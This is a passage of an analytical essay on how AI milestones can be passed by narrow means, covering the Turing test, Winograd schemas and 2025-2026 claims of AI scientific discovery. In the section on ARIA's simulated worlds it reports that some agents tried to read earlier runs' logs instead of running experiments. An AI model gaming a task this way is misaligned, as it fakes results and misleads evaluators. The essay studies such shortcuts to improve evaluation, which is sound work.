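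Deep Blue ran this general kind of search on purpose-built hardware. According to Chollet, even what its builders learned applied only to similar board games.

The narrow means of winning at chess were known early on. Roitblat traces the tree representation to work from around 1950, including Claude Shannon's, some years before Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote. People misjudged how far search could go once computers became fast enough. Estimating the probability that a narrow system would win required predicting the future price of computing, which nobody could work out from the rules of chess.

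### Word statistics and the Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern designed the Winograd Schema Challenge to prevent shortcuts. A well-known example is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't help, because only one word has changed, and the designers thought word statistics wouldn't either. A reader seems to need some idea of what councils and demonstrators want.

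Roitblat points out that in ordinary text, "fear" may occur more often near "councilmen" and "advocate" more often near "demonstrators". A program that only counted such pairings would then get both versions right without knowing what a permit is.

Reversing the roles in the original sentences is an easy way to tell the two explanations apart, since the score on the originals is consistent with both. If the demonstrators refuse the councilmen a permit because "they" feared violence, the answer should switch to the demonstrators, but a program that relies on the pairing will still choose the councilmen.

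Publishing the test created a second way to pass it by narrow means, because the questions or their answers can end up in a system's training data. This is called contamination, and it is very likely for a famous set of sentences with published answers. Roitblat compares it with coaching for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The College Board, which runs the exam, says that 20 hours of practice raises a score by 115 points, and a language model is trained on far more practice material than any student could get through in that time.

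The high scores of 2019 could therefore have come from common sense, word association, memory or a mixture. On WinoGrande, the larger set, Roitblat counts ten models that scored above 85 per cent. These models work in different ways, and their scores do not show which method any of them used.

Roitblat has shown that a shortcut was available, but not that a given model took it. The shortcut does not explain well how the models of 2026 handle pronouns in general. People give them private letters and new contracts every day, full of sentences that no training set contains, and the models usually keep track of who "they" are. Roitblat's other objection holds up better. Resolving pronouns takes only a small part of common sense, and common sense is only one part of general intelligence, so even passing without the shortcut would have been little evidence about the rest.

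### The Turing test and its judges

The Turing test relies on a judge to tell a person from a machine, and people are unreliable judges. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA imitates a psychotherapist by searching for ranked keywords. If the user types "My father is afraid of everybody", the program finds "father", which ranks above "everybody", and outputs a question about what else comes to mind when the user thinks of their father. It also turns "you" into "me", stores remarks containing "my" to return to later, and uses stock replies when nothing else works. Although the program is about 200 lines of code, according to Block, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

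In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced about a third of the judges at a contest in London, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. The persona excused its mistakes. ČT24's *Umělá inteligence s falešnou osobností snadno prošla Turingovým testem lidskosti*, a Czech television report, lists feigned forgetfulness and absent-mindedness among its tricks. The organisers took their pass mark from Turing's remark that an average judge would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this figure comes from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000 and was not part of the test.

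*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a later and much better experiment, with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which one was human. The machines' messages arrived after a delay that mimicked typing. Some models were told only to convince the judge that they were human, and were given background such as recent news. Others also received the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games and internet slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and does not pretend to know much. ELIZA was included to check that the judges were paying attention. The analysis covered 1,023 games. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would be judged human in half of its games.

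| System | Instructions | Wins against students | Wins against online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 clearly passed the standard test. Judges chose it over the real person nearly three times out of four, significantly more often than chance in both groups.

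The rest of the table makes it hard to read the pass as evidence of general intelligence. The same model, with the same knowledge and reasoning ability, won half as often without the persona. Without it, the model did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, although the groups were small and the combined gap, 36 per cent against 23, is probably real. A good test of general ability should clearly separate a language model of 2025 from a keyword program of 1966.

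The judges' behaviour explains much of this. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They mostly based their verdicts on style, such as a typo or a natural tone. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Not knowing something was one of the better signs of a human, so a model had to give less knowledgeable answers than it could. Judges did best when they said something bizarre or tried a standard trick for making a chatbot drop its instructions, but few thought to do either.

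Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks alone cannot explain the result, because the model had to seem more human than an actual person in every game it won. But if judges reward slang and short answers, a machine instructed to produce them can beat a person who is acting naturally. Still, keeping up a character through an unscripted conversation takes a flexible command of language that ELIZA never had, and passing the test is evidence of that command. Jones and Bergen themselves conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness, and intelligence only indirectly.

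Later trials have not changed the picture much. The version of the study that the journal *PNAS* published in 2026 drew on nearly 500 people and included a replication in which some conversations lasted 15 minutes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة تختبر قدرة الذكاء الاصطناعي على تقليد البشر في المحادثة*. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports in its full title that a model passed in Finland. That three-party test was held in Finnish in May 2026, and only 36 people completed it. If each gave one verdict, the margin of error was about 16 percentage points either way, so judges who could identify the machine 60 per cent of the time might easily have seemed to be guessing.

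The wording of the task matters as well. *Who are you?* also describes an online game with over 1.5 million players, in which each player had two minutes with a single partner and no human to compare it with. Players correctly identified their partner as a human or a bot in 68 per cent of all games, but in only 60 per cent of games where the partner was a bot.

Machines have so far made even worse judges than people. Qubit's Hungarian article *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) reports on an experiment at Université Paris Cité in which seven language models from about mid-2025 questioned hidden partners. The models recognised a machine in 3 of 49 tests when it had minimal instructions, and never when it had a detailed persona. They correctly judged real people to be human in 123 of 140 tests (88 per cent), but they gave the same verdict to 94 per cent of the minimally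 instructed machines, so it carried practically no information.

### Racter, degenerate solutions and proxy tasks

Sometimes a system reaches a milestone because people reward the result for being new, even without a clever method or a gullible judge. In 1984 a program called Racter was credited with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, 120 pages of stories, aphorisms, poems and imaginary conversations. One passage begins, "Happily and sloppily a skipping jackal watches an aloof crow." If the milestone had been the first book written by a computer, it would have counted as reached that year. The book was published because a computer had written it, and a human author would probably not have found a publisher for the same manuscript.

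The software engineer Steve Newman uses Racter to illustrate a degenerate solution, which satisfies the wording of a milestone but not its purpose. Milestones of the form "an AI does this for the first time" are especially vulnerable to such solutions, because a single fluke is enough. He gives the example of an AI that contributes to public software projects without supervision. A program that found spelling mistakes in the comments and sent in corrections might qualify, though it could not write software. A simple precaution against successes like Racter's would be to have editors judge the work before they learn who or what wrote it, and to require several acceptances.

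Newman also objects to proxy tasks, which are easily scored tasks that stand in for the ability one wants to know about. Chess stood in for thinking, and the bar exam for practising law. GPT-4 passed the bar exam with the help of an enormous amount of training text, but it lacked the memory and reliable long reasoning that a lawyer needs. Proxies are attractive because they contain everything relevant and are easy to mark. The same features suit a narrow method, which never has to deal with anything outside the task.

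He would therefore define milestones by real work with economic consequences. Past forecasts partly support him. People repeatedly expected machines to pass artificial tests later than they did, but were too optimistic about self-driving cars, where the test was the actual job. However, a milestone based on real work can also be reached without the ability it is meant to measure. An enthusiastic manager may replace staff with an AI that cannot yet do their work, and an observer who counts replaced jobs would record a success.

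Newman also wants milestones to be unambiguous, easy to evaluate and related to something important, but these aims conflict. The easier a milestone is to evaluate, the more it tends to resemble a proxy. A designer therefore has to decide how much clarity to give up. A set of milestones with different weaknesses is safer than a single milestone designed to meet every requirement.

### Buying skill

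Chollet gives a more general explanation of why narrow means work so often. He argues that builders can produce skill at any task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's makers did, or by supplying training data.

He illustrates the second with a program that stores every situation it has met together with the right action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and takes the same action. This is close to Block's machine, except that it accepts near matches, which makes it physically possible. Given unlimited practice data, it could master any video game without improving its ability to cope with anything else.

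OpenAI Five, a system that beat leading players at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, shows that extensive training on one task can produce great but fragile skill. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, yet within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that beat it reliably. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet concludes that a test should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights in his full formula, his definition is roughly

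intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, and experience is what it learns from. Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system's priors and experience have prepared it for. If one player becomes competent at a new card game after ten hands and another after ten million, they get the same score on a test of skill, but the first scores far higher on Chollet's measure.

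For this to work, the tasks have to be new to the developer as well as to the system. Otherwise the developer can solve them and write the solution into the program. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. According to Chollet, the person who solved them was its developer, Thomas Evans. Chollet built ARC, a set of visual puzzles, to meet this requirement.

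Nobody has a good way to measure the denominator in Chollet's ratio, because it is unclear how much knowledge evolution has given a newborn child, or how much of a language model's training text bears on a particular question. Also, not everyone who wants AGI wants efficiency. Under OpenAI's charter, a system that outperformed people at most paid work would qualify as AGI, however much data it had been trained on. A company with enough money to train its system for one job after another might meet that definition, even if Chollet would rate the system poorly. His measure would still be useful to the company's customers, because such a system would fail at jobs that nobody had thought to train it for.

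### What is hard for people

Milestones are usually tasks that people find hard, and Chollet shows that a machine can do such tasks without general ability. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can learn much else. Skill at chess is therefore good evidence of general ability in a person. The same inference fails for a machine if its builders gave it the skill.

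Alfred Binet and his successors could not measure intelligence directly, so their school tests measured things that tend to accompany it, such as vocabulary. Children learn words through their own experience, and quicker children tend to learn more of them. As Roitblat observes, a model's designers determine its vocabulary, so the size of that vocabulary is not evidence of the model's intelligence.

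The roboticist Hans Moravec noted in the 1980s that computers could reach adult level at draughts and intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This observation, known as Moravec's paradox, has an evolutionary explanation. Perception and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing any effort. Abstract reasoning is recent and people are not especially good at it, so it feels hard. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor measure of how much computation it needs.

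The travelling salesman problem shows how much a problem's difficulty depends on the solver. People shown a map with a few towns can quickly find a nearly shortest round trip by eye. When asked for the longest round trip instead, they do worse than one of the simplest computer rules, which is to always go to the farthest unvisited town. The two problems are much the same for a program. Chollet attributes the difference in human performance to the spatial skills we evolved for getting around.

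How hard a task is for people gives some guidance about how soon machines will manage it. Machines are likely to succeed early at tasks that people find hard because they lack data or working memory, but may take much longer on tasks that people find easy because of built-in knowledge. Such forecasts depend on knowing why a task is hard for people, and most lists of milestones record only that it is hard.

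### Moving the goalposts

Each time a milestone is reached, some people say that it never measured intelligence, and others accuse them of moving the goalposts. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described critics who responded to every success, from good checkers onwards, by saying "that's not thinking". Chollet thinks her complaint confuses intelligence with what it produces. Researchers used intelligence to build a chess program, but the program is only the product of that intelligence, as a printed proof is the product of a mathematician's.

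His distinction justifies many of the critics' objections, but any critic could use it as an excuse. A reasonable test is whether somebody stated the objection before a system reached the milestone. By that standard, rejecting the Turing test as a sign of general intelligence is legitimate. Keith Gunderson questioned the reliability of human judges in 1964, and Block described his machine in 1981, long before any system passed the three-party version. *RogueAI* (2026) reports that language models routinely pass in casual settings and that few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence. The researchers who don't are not necessarily making excuses, since many of them could cite a doubt that predates the models.

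Raising an objection early is not enough, however. Someone who says in advance that no behaviour could ever show intelligence doesn't have to change the standard later, because no machine could meet it. Roitblat comes close to this when he denies that any set of benchmarks could demonstrate generality. The position is consistent, but it would have been the same whatever machines had done, so no new failure or success can support it.

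An objection raised after a milestone is reached can still be fair, because narrow means are sometimes discovered only then, as when someone finds the test questions in the training data. The critic should name the means and a task that the system ought to fail if the criticism is right. The reversed Winograd sentences are one such task, and the ordinary players who beat OpenAI Five supplied another. It is an evasion to say only that the machine does not really understand, without being able to describe a situation where the lack of understanding would show.

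The hardest case is the person who sincerely proposed a milestone and then gives it up. Anyone who expected chess to need general intelligence was entitled to drop it as a milestone in 1997, because Deep Blue's design was known and it could only play chess. But they had been badly wrong about what a narrow system could do, and should have less confidence in the next milestone they propose.

Enthusiasts, like sceptics, can change the standard for a milestone, in their case by lowering it. The organisers of the 2014 contest did so when they turned Turing's forecast into a pass mark. The safeguard against both is to publish the pass mark beforehand, along with the narrow means that would void a pass and the follow-up task that would detect them. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance and included ELIZA among the systems tested, so their readers could see that GPT-4.5 had passed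 and how much of the pass depended on a teenager's slang.

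## Autonomous scientific discovery

Discovery is appealing as a milestone largely because it seems free of the contamination that undermined the exams, since a system cannot be trained on an answer that nobody has found yet. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies announced a series of discoveries, and other scientists disputed several of them, often over how much of the work the AI had done.

A discovery is a true finding that nobody had before. A system makes one autonomously to the extent that people leave the work to it. That work includes choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing a test, carrying it out, interpreting the result, recognising why it matters and getting others to confirm it. A company can say that its model made a discovery even if the model did only two of these steps and the staff did the rest.

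Human scientists also need other people to confirm their work, so outside checking doesn't make a machine less autonomous. Systems can be sorted into four grades by their role in the other six steps. An instrument performs one step, typically a calculation or a prediction, and people do the rest. A collaborator takes part in several steps while people steer it. A closed-loop system goes from hypothesis to interpretation and back to a new hypothesis without human intervention. An autonomous scientist would also choose the question and recognise how important the answer is.

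These grades measure how independently a system works, not how many fields it can work in. One system could run closed-loop experiments in a narrow area of biology for years, while another that was useful in every science might need a person at every step.

### Why discovery might need general ability

The best-known version of the milestone is the Nobel Turing Challenge, which the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano set out most fully in 2021. He called on researchers to build, by 2050, a highly autonomous AI scientist that makes discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. In a 2025 overview of the field, the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett defined AGI as an artificial scientist, which makes discovery part of what AGI is rather than just a sign of it. A single discovery would still not be enough to meet this definition, since a scientist can move on to other problems after finishing one.

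Research draws on many skills, including reading, planning, calculation and handling equipment, but a machine needs only those for the steps that people leave to it. If its builders choose its field in advance, they can replace much of a human researcher's versatility with a good database and some standard procedures.

A new discovery is better evidence of general ability, because a system cannot recite an answer that nobody has written down. But narrow programs can also make new discoveries. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes such programs from Krenn's group, which design physics experiments. In 2017 this work produced a new way to entangle photons, and the physicists usually needed weeks to understand why such a design worked.

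Judgement about which questions to pursue is harder to automate. Krenn's group asked more than a hundred research group leaders in Germany's Max Planck Society to rate AI-generated research ideas. Even with over 4,000 rated ideas, Krenn and Champion still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting, so developers have no rule to program into a machine. Kitano proposed doing without such a rule by having a machine generate and test so many hypotheses that it could try nearly all the questions instead of picking the right one. This works when each test needs only a little computing time or a dish of yeast, but not when it needs a particle accelerator or a ten-year clinical trial. Fields with such demanding tests would therefore be the best places to assess a machine's judgement in choosing questions.

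### Adam and AlphaFold

A robot scientist called Adam ran the closed loop as early as 2009. Ross King and colleagues built it at Aberystwyth University in Wales and described it in *The Automation of Science*. Adam worked on "orphan" enzymes, which biologists believed baker's yeast must have but could not match to a known gene. It started from a logical model of yeast metabolism, looked up genes that make similar enzymes in other organisms, and hypothesized that the closest yeast equivalent did the same job. To test a hypothesis, it grew a strain lacking that gene with and without selected nutrients, measured the growth, and calculated whether chance could explain the difference.

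Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found statistical support for 12. King's team confirmed some of the conclusions by hand. They also found in the literature that earlier experiments had already strongly supported six of the hypotheses. Adam had treated those six as open questions because its database was incomplete.

Even without those six, Adam had made some modest discoveries without human intervention. But it was still a narrow system. King's team had supplied its model of metabolism, its method of forming hypotheses and the one kind of experiment it could run. It could not have studied earthquakes, or even mice, without being rebuilt. A narrow system is very likely to complete a loop designed around one type of question, so doing so is hardly evidence of generality.

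AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, produced a far more important result with far less autonomy. The question of how a protein's sequence of amino acids determines its shape was about fifty years old. People chose the question, collected the known structures used as training data, and decided what to do with the predictions, while the program only predicted the structures. It was tested unusually well in 2020, in a contest that used proteins whose structures laboratories had measured but not yet published, so neither the program nor its developers could know the answers. For about two-thirds of the proteins, its predictions were roughly as accurate as laboratory measurements.

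DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. The program therefore came close to Kitano's standard 26 years early, but it was an instrument and did not work autonomously. The prize committee judged how much the result mattered to chemistry, which is little evidence of what else the program could do. According to Fortune (2026), people now working on AI agents for laboratories want the agents, unlike AlphaFold, to work with research teams throughout the scientific process. Agents that did so would be a better sign of generality than another AlphaFold, even if each result were smaller.

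### The gene-transfer hypothesis

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, uses several agents built on Gemini, a general language model, to propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them against one another. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how certain mobile pieces of DNA get into many different species of bacteria, a question they had worked on for about a decade. The team had an answer but had not yet published it. The DNA packs itself into a virus-like shell and picks up tails from various viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria it can enter. After two days the system ranked that explanation first among five.

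The test resembled AlphaFold's contest in that the answer existed but was unpublished. But New Scientist then pointed out that the system had been given the team's 2023 paper, which showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The system still had to work out that the tails could also come from outside the infected cell. Penadés agreed that the parts of the answer were already public and said the system had put them together.

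The co-scientist did something useful, since many good hypotheses combine published findings. But it had much less left to work out than a decade of research suggests. The researchers had assumed that the DNA took its tails only from viruses in the same cell, and a system that overlooked this assumption could have reached the right answer without any insight. Judging how likely that was would require the system's results on many such questions, not only the one that made the news.

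### The enzymes in the jumbo phages

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery in which its model Claude had taken more of the steps. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that biologists at the company told Claude to search a massive database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. A group of 950 agents searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, which were narrowed to a shortlist of 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind today's main gene-editing tools.

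The system is found in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biologists supplied five examples of reverse transcriptases and that the agents wrote their own search software. The company also said that its AI had independently found the raw data from a 2022 experiment on infected microbes, and that the data showed high levels of the RNA in question. People performed the laboratory experiments. Nobody has yet established what the enzymes do. Scripps News quotes Aaron Engelhart, a University of Minnesota scientist who was not involved, as saying that the results are very interesting but do not demonstrate gene editing.

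People chose the enzyme family and the database but left Claude to decide what was interesting. The case is worth debating because that decision took a little of the judgement that AlphaFold never needed.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied the same enzymes for four years. He had used Claude throughout his research and had shared drafts of his dissertation and an unpublished manuscript on the enzymes with it. His group had also analysed the same 2022 experiment a year earlier and had told Claude about it. He suspected that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre concedes that he cannot be sure, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there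 is no established evidence that the company used his work.

If Claude found the enzymes without help, Mestre's earlier work means Anthropic can't take credit for being first, but the finding is still evidence of Claude's ability. The earlier work would even strengthen that evidence, because an independent expert had judged the same pattern worth four years of study. If details of that work leaked to Claude, then Claude only recognised a known pattern in a database.

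Anthropic's denial covers only one way that could have happened. A company Mestre had advised filed a patent in 2023 that included his enzymes, and patent applications normally become public after 18 months. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many people in the field knew about these systems, so other traces may be online. But Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme and claims only the repeating pattern beside it as new. Mestre's group had found that pattern more than a year before but apparently had not published it.

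Publishing the agents' full logs would help readers check whether the agent arrived at the pattern by comparing sequences or went straight to it. A better test would be to run the same agents on a dozen other enzyme families and have specialists judge the findings. Claude should find other patterns if it found the first by skill, but not if it relied on an unacknowledged hint.

### Physics with a language model

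In early 2026, Andrew Strominger of Harvard took a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, to OpenAI. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that he chose it because several physicists working together had failed to solve it but understood it well enough to state it clearly. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and a more powerful internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. Four physicists then spent a week checking the calculation by hand and writing the paper. One of them, Alex Lupsasca of OpenAI, called the result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI.

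Strominger said he might never have found the solution himself, so the model's contribution was substantial. But a large part of a theorist's work is finding a problem that is open, important and clearly stated, and he had done that before the model started.

In November, Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, used GPT-6 Astra to work on an old problem in defining the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, on a grid of points. The blog post *AI and Chiral Fermions* quotes a statement in which Craig says he proposed a strategy and revised it over several rounds with Astra and outside experts before arriving at a proof that Astra led. As far as the blogger knows, Craig had never written a paper on this branch of physics. Supplying expertise that a user lacks is better evidence of an assistant's breadth than speeding up a specialist's work.

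The most ambitious claim is a quantum theory of gravity in empty space, which Chandrasekaran (2026) proposed on 25 November 2026 in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*. Einstein's general relativity describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime, and the usual way of applying quantum mechanics to it produces infinities. Chandrasekaran starts with a region of spacetime bounded by the light spreading out from one event and the light converging on a later one. He solves Einstein's constraints on that boundary, turns the remaining variables into quantum ones, and joins neighbouring regions by summing over the states on their shared border. He obtains a finite result for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. He also recovers the known formula for the entropy of a black hole and, as an approximation, Einstein's equations.

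Two of those three checks reproduce results that physicists already accepted. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) explains why that carries less weight than a prediction. General relativity accounted for an anomaly in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds per century, which astronomers had known about for decades. Physicists still wanted a real prediction. The theory gave one for how much the Sun should bend starlight, and observers checked it during the 1919 eclipse. The graviton calculation is new, but no experiment can test it. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* adds that the preprint offers nothing measurable at present, leaves out matter, and relies on a step that a footnote calls heuristic.

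Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, doubts that the theory works even on paper. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), he accepts the classical part of the derivation but objects that the preprint assumes the central symmetry of general relativity as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies the axioms. He also says that the recovery of Einstein's equations depends on an operator that Chandrasekaran never constructs. The entropy result depends on a region having finitely many states, and he says the argument for this effectively assumes its conclusion by taking a certain quantity to be finite.

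Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this approach and check the preprint against them. They listed 21 and judged that the preprint solves one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. Oppenheim has a rival theory and says he has not verified every detail of the agents' work, so this count is weaker evidence than his own three objections. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* collected a range of other reactions. The mathematician Peter Woit dismissed the paper as worthless and a publicity stunt, while the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri observed that it contains work that would once have taken years.

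No computer program can settle the dispute, because physics has no equivalent of the Lean proof checker, which could certify the Riemann hypothesis proof that Anthropic's Claude helped produce the same month. Peer review is a weak substitute. The blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* recalls that the journal *Physics Letters B* had earlier published an article based on an idea from GPT-5, which Oppenheim examined and found to be wrong.

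Whether the theory turns out to be right has little bearing on the question of autonomy, because a physicist developed it with a very capable AI collaborator. Chandrasekaran, who works at both OpenAI and Stanford, writes that he developed several of the calculations and proofs in "detailed, back and forth collaboration" with Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens. He described his method in October in connection with another project, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026). The scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers are relevant, while the agents calculate, explore alternatives and review arguments.

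| Case | Question | Hypothesis | Test | Interpretation | Importance | Confirmation | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 2009 | People | Machine | Machine | Machine | People | Partly by hand, by its builders | Closed loop |
| AlphaFold, 2020 | People | Machine (the predicted shape) | People | People | People | Blind contest | Instrument |
| AI co-scientist, 2025 | People | Machine | People | People | Machine ranked the ideas, people judged them | Unpublished experiments | Collaborator |
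| Gluon formula, 2026 | People | Machine | Machine (a proof) | People | People | By hand, by the authors | Collaborator |
| Viral enzymes, 2026 | People | Machine | Machine in databases, people in the laboratory | Both | Machine picked the candidate, people judged it | Function unknown | Collaborator |
| Gravity preprint, 2026 | People | People, with help | Both (calculations) | Both | People | Contested | Collaborator |

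People chose the question in every case. Adam has the highest grade and is also one of the two narrowest systems, so autonomy and generality have not risen together. *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (VentureBeat, 2026), an enthusiastic review of the November 2026 results, still concluded that human researchers set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

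### Controlled tests

Announced discoveries are a poor sample, because nobody announces a failure. Three sets of tests from 2026 report both.

TheoPhysEval repeats the co-scientist's test on a larger scale with better safeguards. Suvrat Raju, a physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bangalore, and a colleague asked other physicists for small research results that had never appeared anywhere. unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026) reports that some contributors gave up the chance to publish their results elsewhere. The final set has 50 problems, each of which would take a leading expert about a day to solve.

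With access to the web and other tools, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 theoretical physics problems at an average cost of under $3. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) also reports scores of 46 for Claude Opus 5.5, 34 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 27 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 21 for GLM 5.3. Removing internet access changed the scores little. The team initially gave Astra a score of nearly 90 per cent. They then showed it the human answers to find out where it had gone wrong, and it pointed out subtle mistakes in those answers, which experts confirmed. The difference between the two scores implies that about four of the 50 human answers were wrong. There may be more, since nobody had a reason to recheck an answer on which the model and the physicist agreed.

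The result is strong evidence that Astra can do one step of research across many areas of theoretical physics, which is to carry a well-posed calculation through to an unpublished answer. But the problems test the use of known methods, and each was guaranteed to have a definite answer, a guarantee researchers never have. The test was saturated when it came out, and Raju says he will not write a second set because the contributors have already submitted the hardest problems they could.

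ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, tested the cycle of hypothesis and experiment in simulated worlds. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert, ARIA's set of language-model agents, which investigates five such worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relations. Each world has about five hidden laws that differ from those on Earth, so textbook knowledge does not help. An Explorer agent takes first readings with the three to six instruments available. A Theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, a Director chooses one, and a Technician carries it out. The cycle repeats until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

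ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run. GPT-5.5 found all five laws in chemistry and all but one of the relations in the causal world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal relation but only two of the chemistry laws. In ecology, genetics and physics, neither model found more than three of the five laws, and there were some laws that no model found. GPT-5.5 therefore discovered at most about 18 of the roughly 25 laws. Scores had risen considerably in six months, and stronger models have appeared since these tests came out in June.

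ARIA's scoring was generous because it counted only the best of a model's three runs. If a model has an even chance of finding each of five laws, independently, in any run, it will find an average of 2.5 laws per run, but about 3.4 in the best of three. The scoring also deducted nothing for laws that a model made up, so extra guesses could raise a score but never lower it. In a real laboratory, each false law would waste months of somebody's work.

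The tests still come closer than any of the announced discoveries to isolating the ability in question. The designers keep the laws secret, the models have no specialised training for these worlds, and the same agents must work in five different subjects. The uneven scores also suggest that a single general skill at experimenting does not explain the results, because one model found every law in chemistry while the other found only two but did better in the causal world.

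ARIA also had to seal off each run, because early runs left old logs where the agents could see them, and some agents tried to read the previous attempts instead of doing experiments. Such leaks can happen even in a simulation that one team controls, so a claim that a system made a discovery independently while on the open internet needs a careful account of what the system could see.

In another test, Albert had to mix 40 base compounds into the best possible material while paying for each experiment. ARIA ran 50 attempts in each configuration. Letting the agents write their own programs, or keep notes on strategy from one run to the next, helped surprisingly little. The programs were sometimes useful, but the agents sometimes got stuck debugging them.

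Only the third set of tests involved physical experiments. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude designed proteins to bind to chosen targets, with minimal human involvement after the first prompt. Adaptyv Bio, which runs an automated laboratory, made and measured the designs and released the data together with Anthropic. Claude produced at least one working binder for 14 of 15 targets. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), 354 of Claude's 1,320 designs worked, or 27 per cent, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in typical current work. Anthropic included two targets from recent competitions so that Claude could not rely on recorded successes.

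Claude designed the proteins using existing specialist software, much as a trained biologist would, so some of the credit belongs to those narrow tools. A fair comparison would give the same tools to a competent graduate student and to a simple script. Still, unlike Adam and AlphaFold, Claude was not built specifically for its scientific task.

### Judging an announced discovery

The protein campaign is more convincing than the enzyme search, although its results are less exciting, because the company reported how many designs failed. Without that number an outsider cannot tell skill from persistence. If each attempt has probability p of producing something that looks like a discovery, and the attempts are independent, then among N attempts

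P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, 200 attempts will produce at least one success 98 per cent of the time. A company that runs agents on 200 problems and publishes only the best result could therefore make a mediocre system look brilliant. The result would be a real and useful discovery, but weak evidence of the system's ability. The same applies to systems that write machine-learning papers, where a single acceptance means little unless the number of submissions is known.

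Recording a model's answer before anyone knows the correct one rules out the possibility that the correct answer was in its training data. Both AlphaFold's contest and the protein campaign met this condition; in the latter, Claude had to submit its designs before the laboratory measured anything. For past breakthroughs, the nearest equivalent is to withhold everything written after a certain date from the model, as in the proposed Einstein test.

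A general researcher has a wider range than a good specialised one, and range is where the models of 2026 differ most from their predecessors. Claude has searched viral genomes and designed proteins, and Astra has worked on gravity and on the Standard Model, without anyone rebuilding them between tasks. Anyone who attributes these successes to narrow abilities now has to explain all of them. But in nearly every case a person supplied a clear question, and a calculation, a proof or a quick measurement could check the answer, so the successes may partly reflect one shared skill at well-posed problems.

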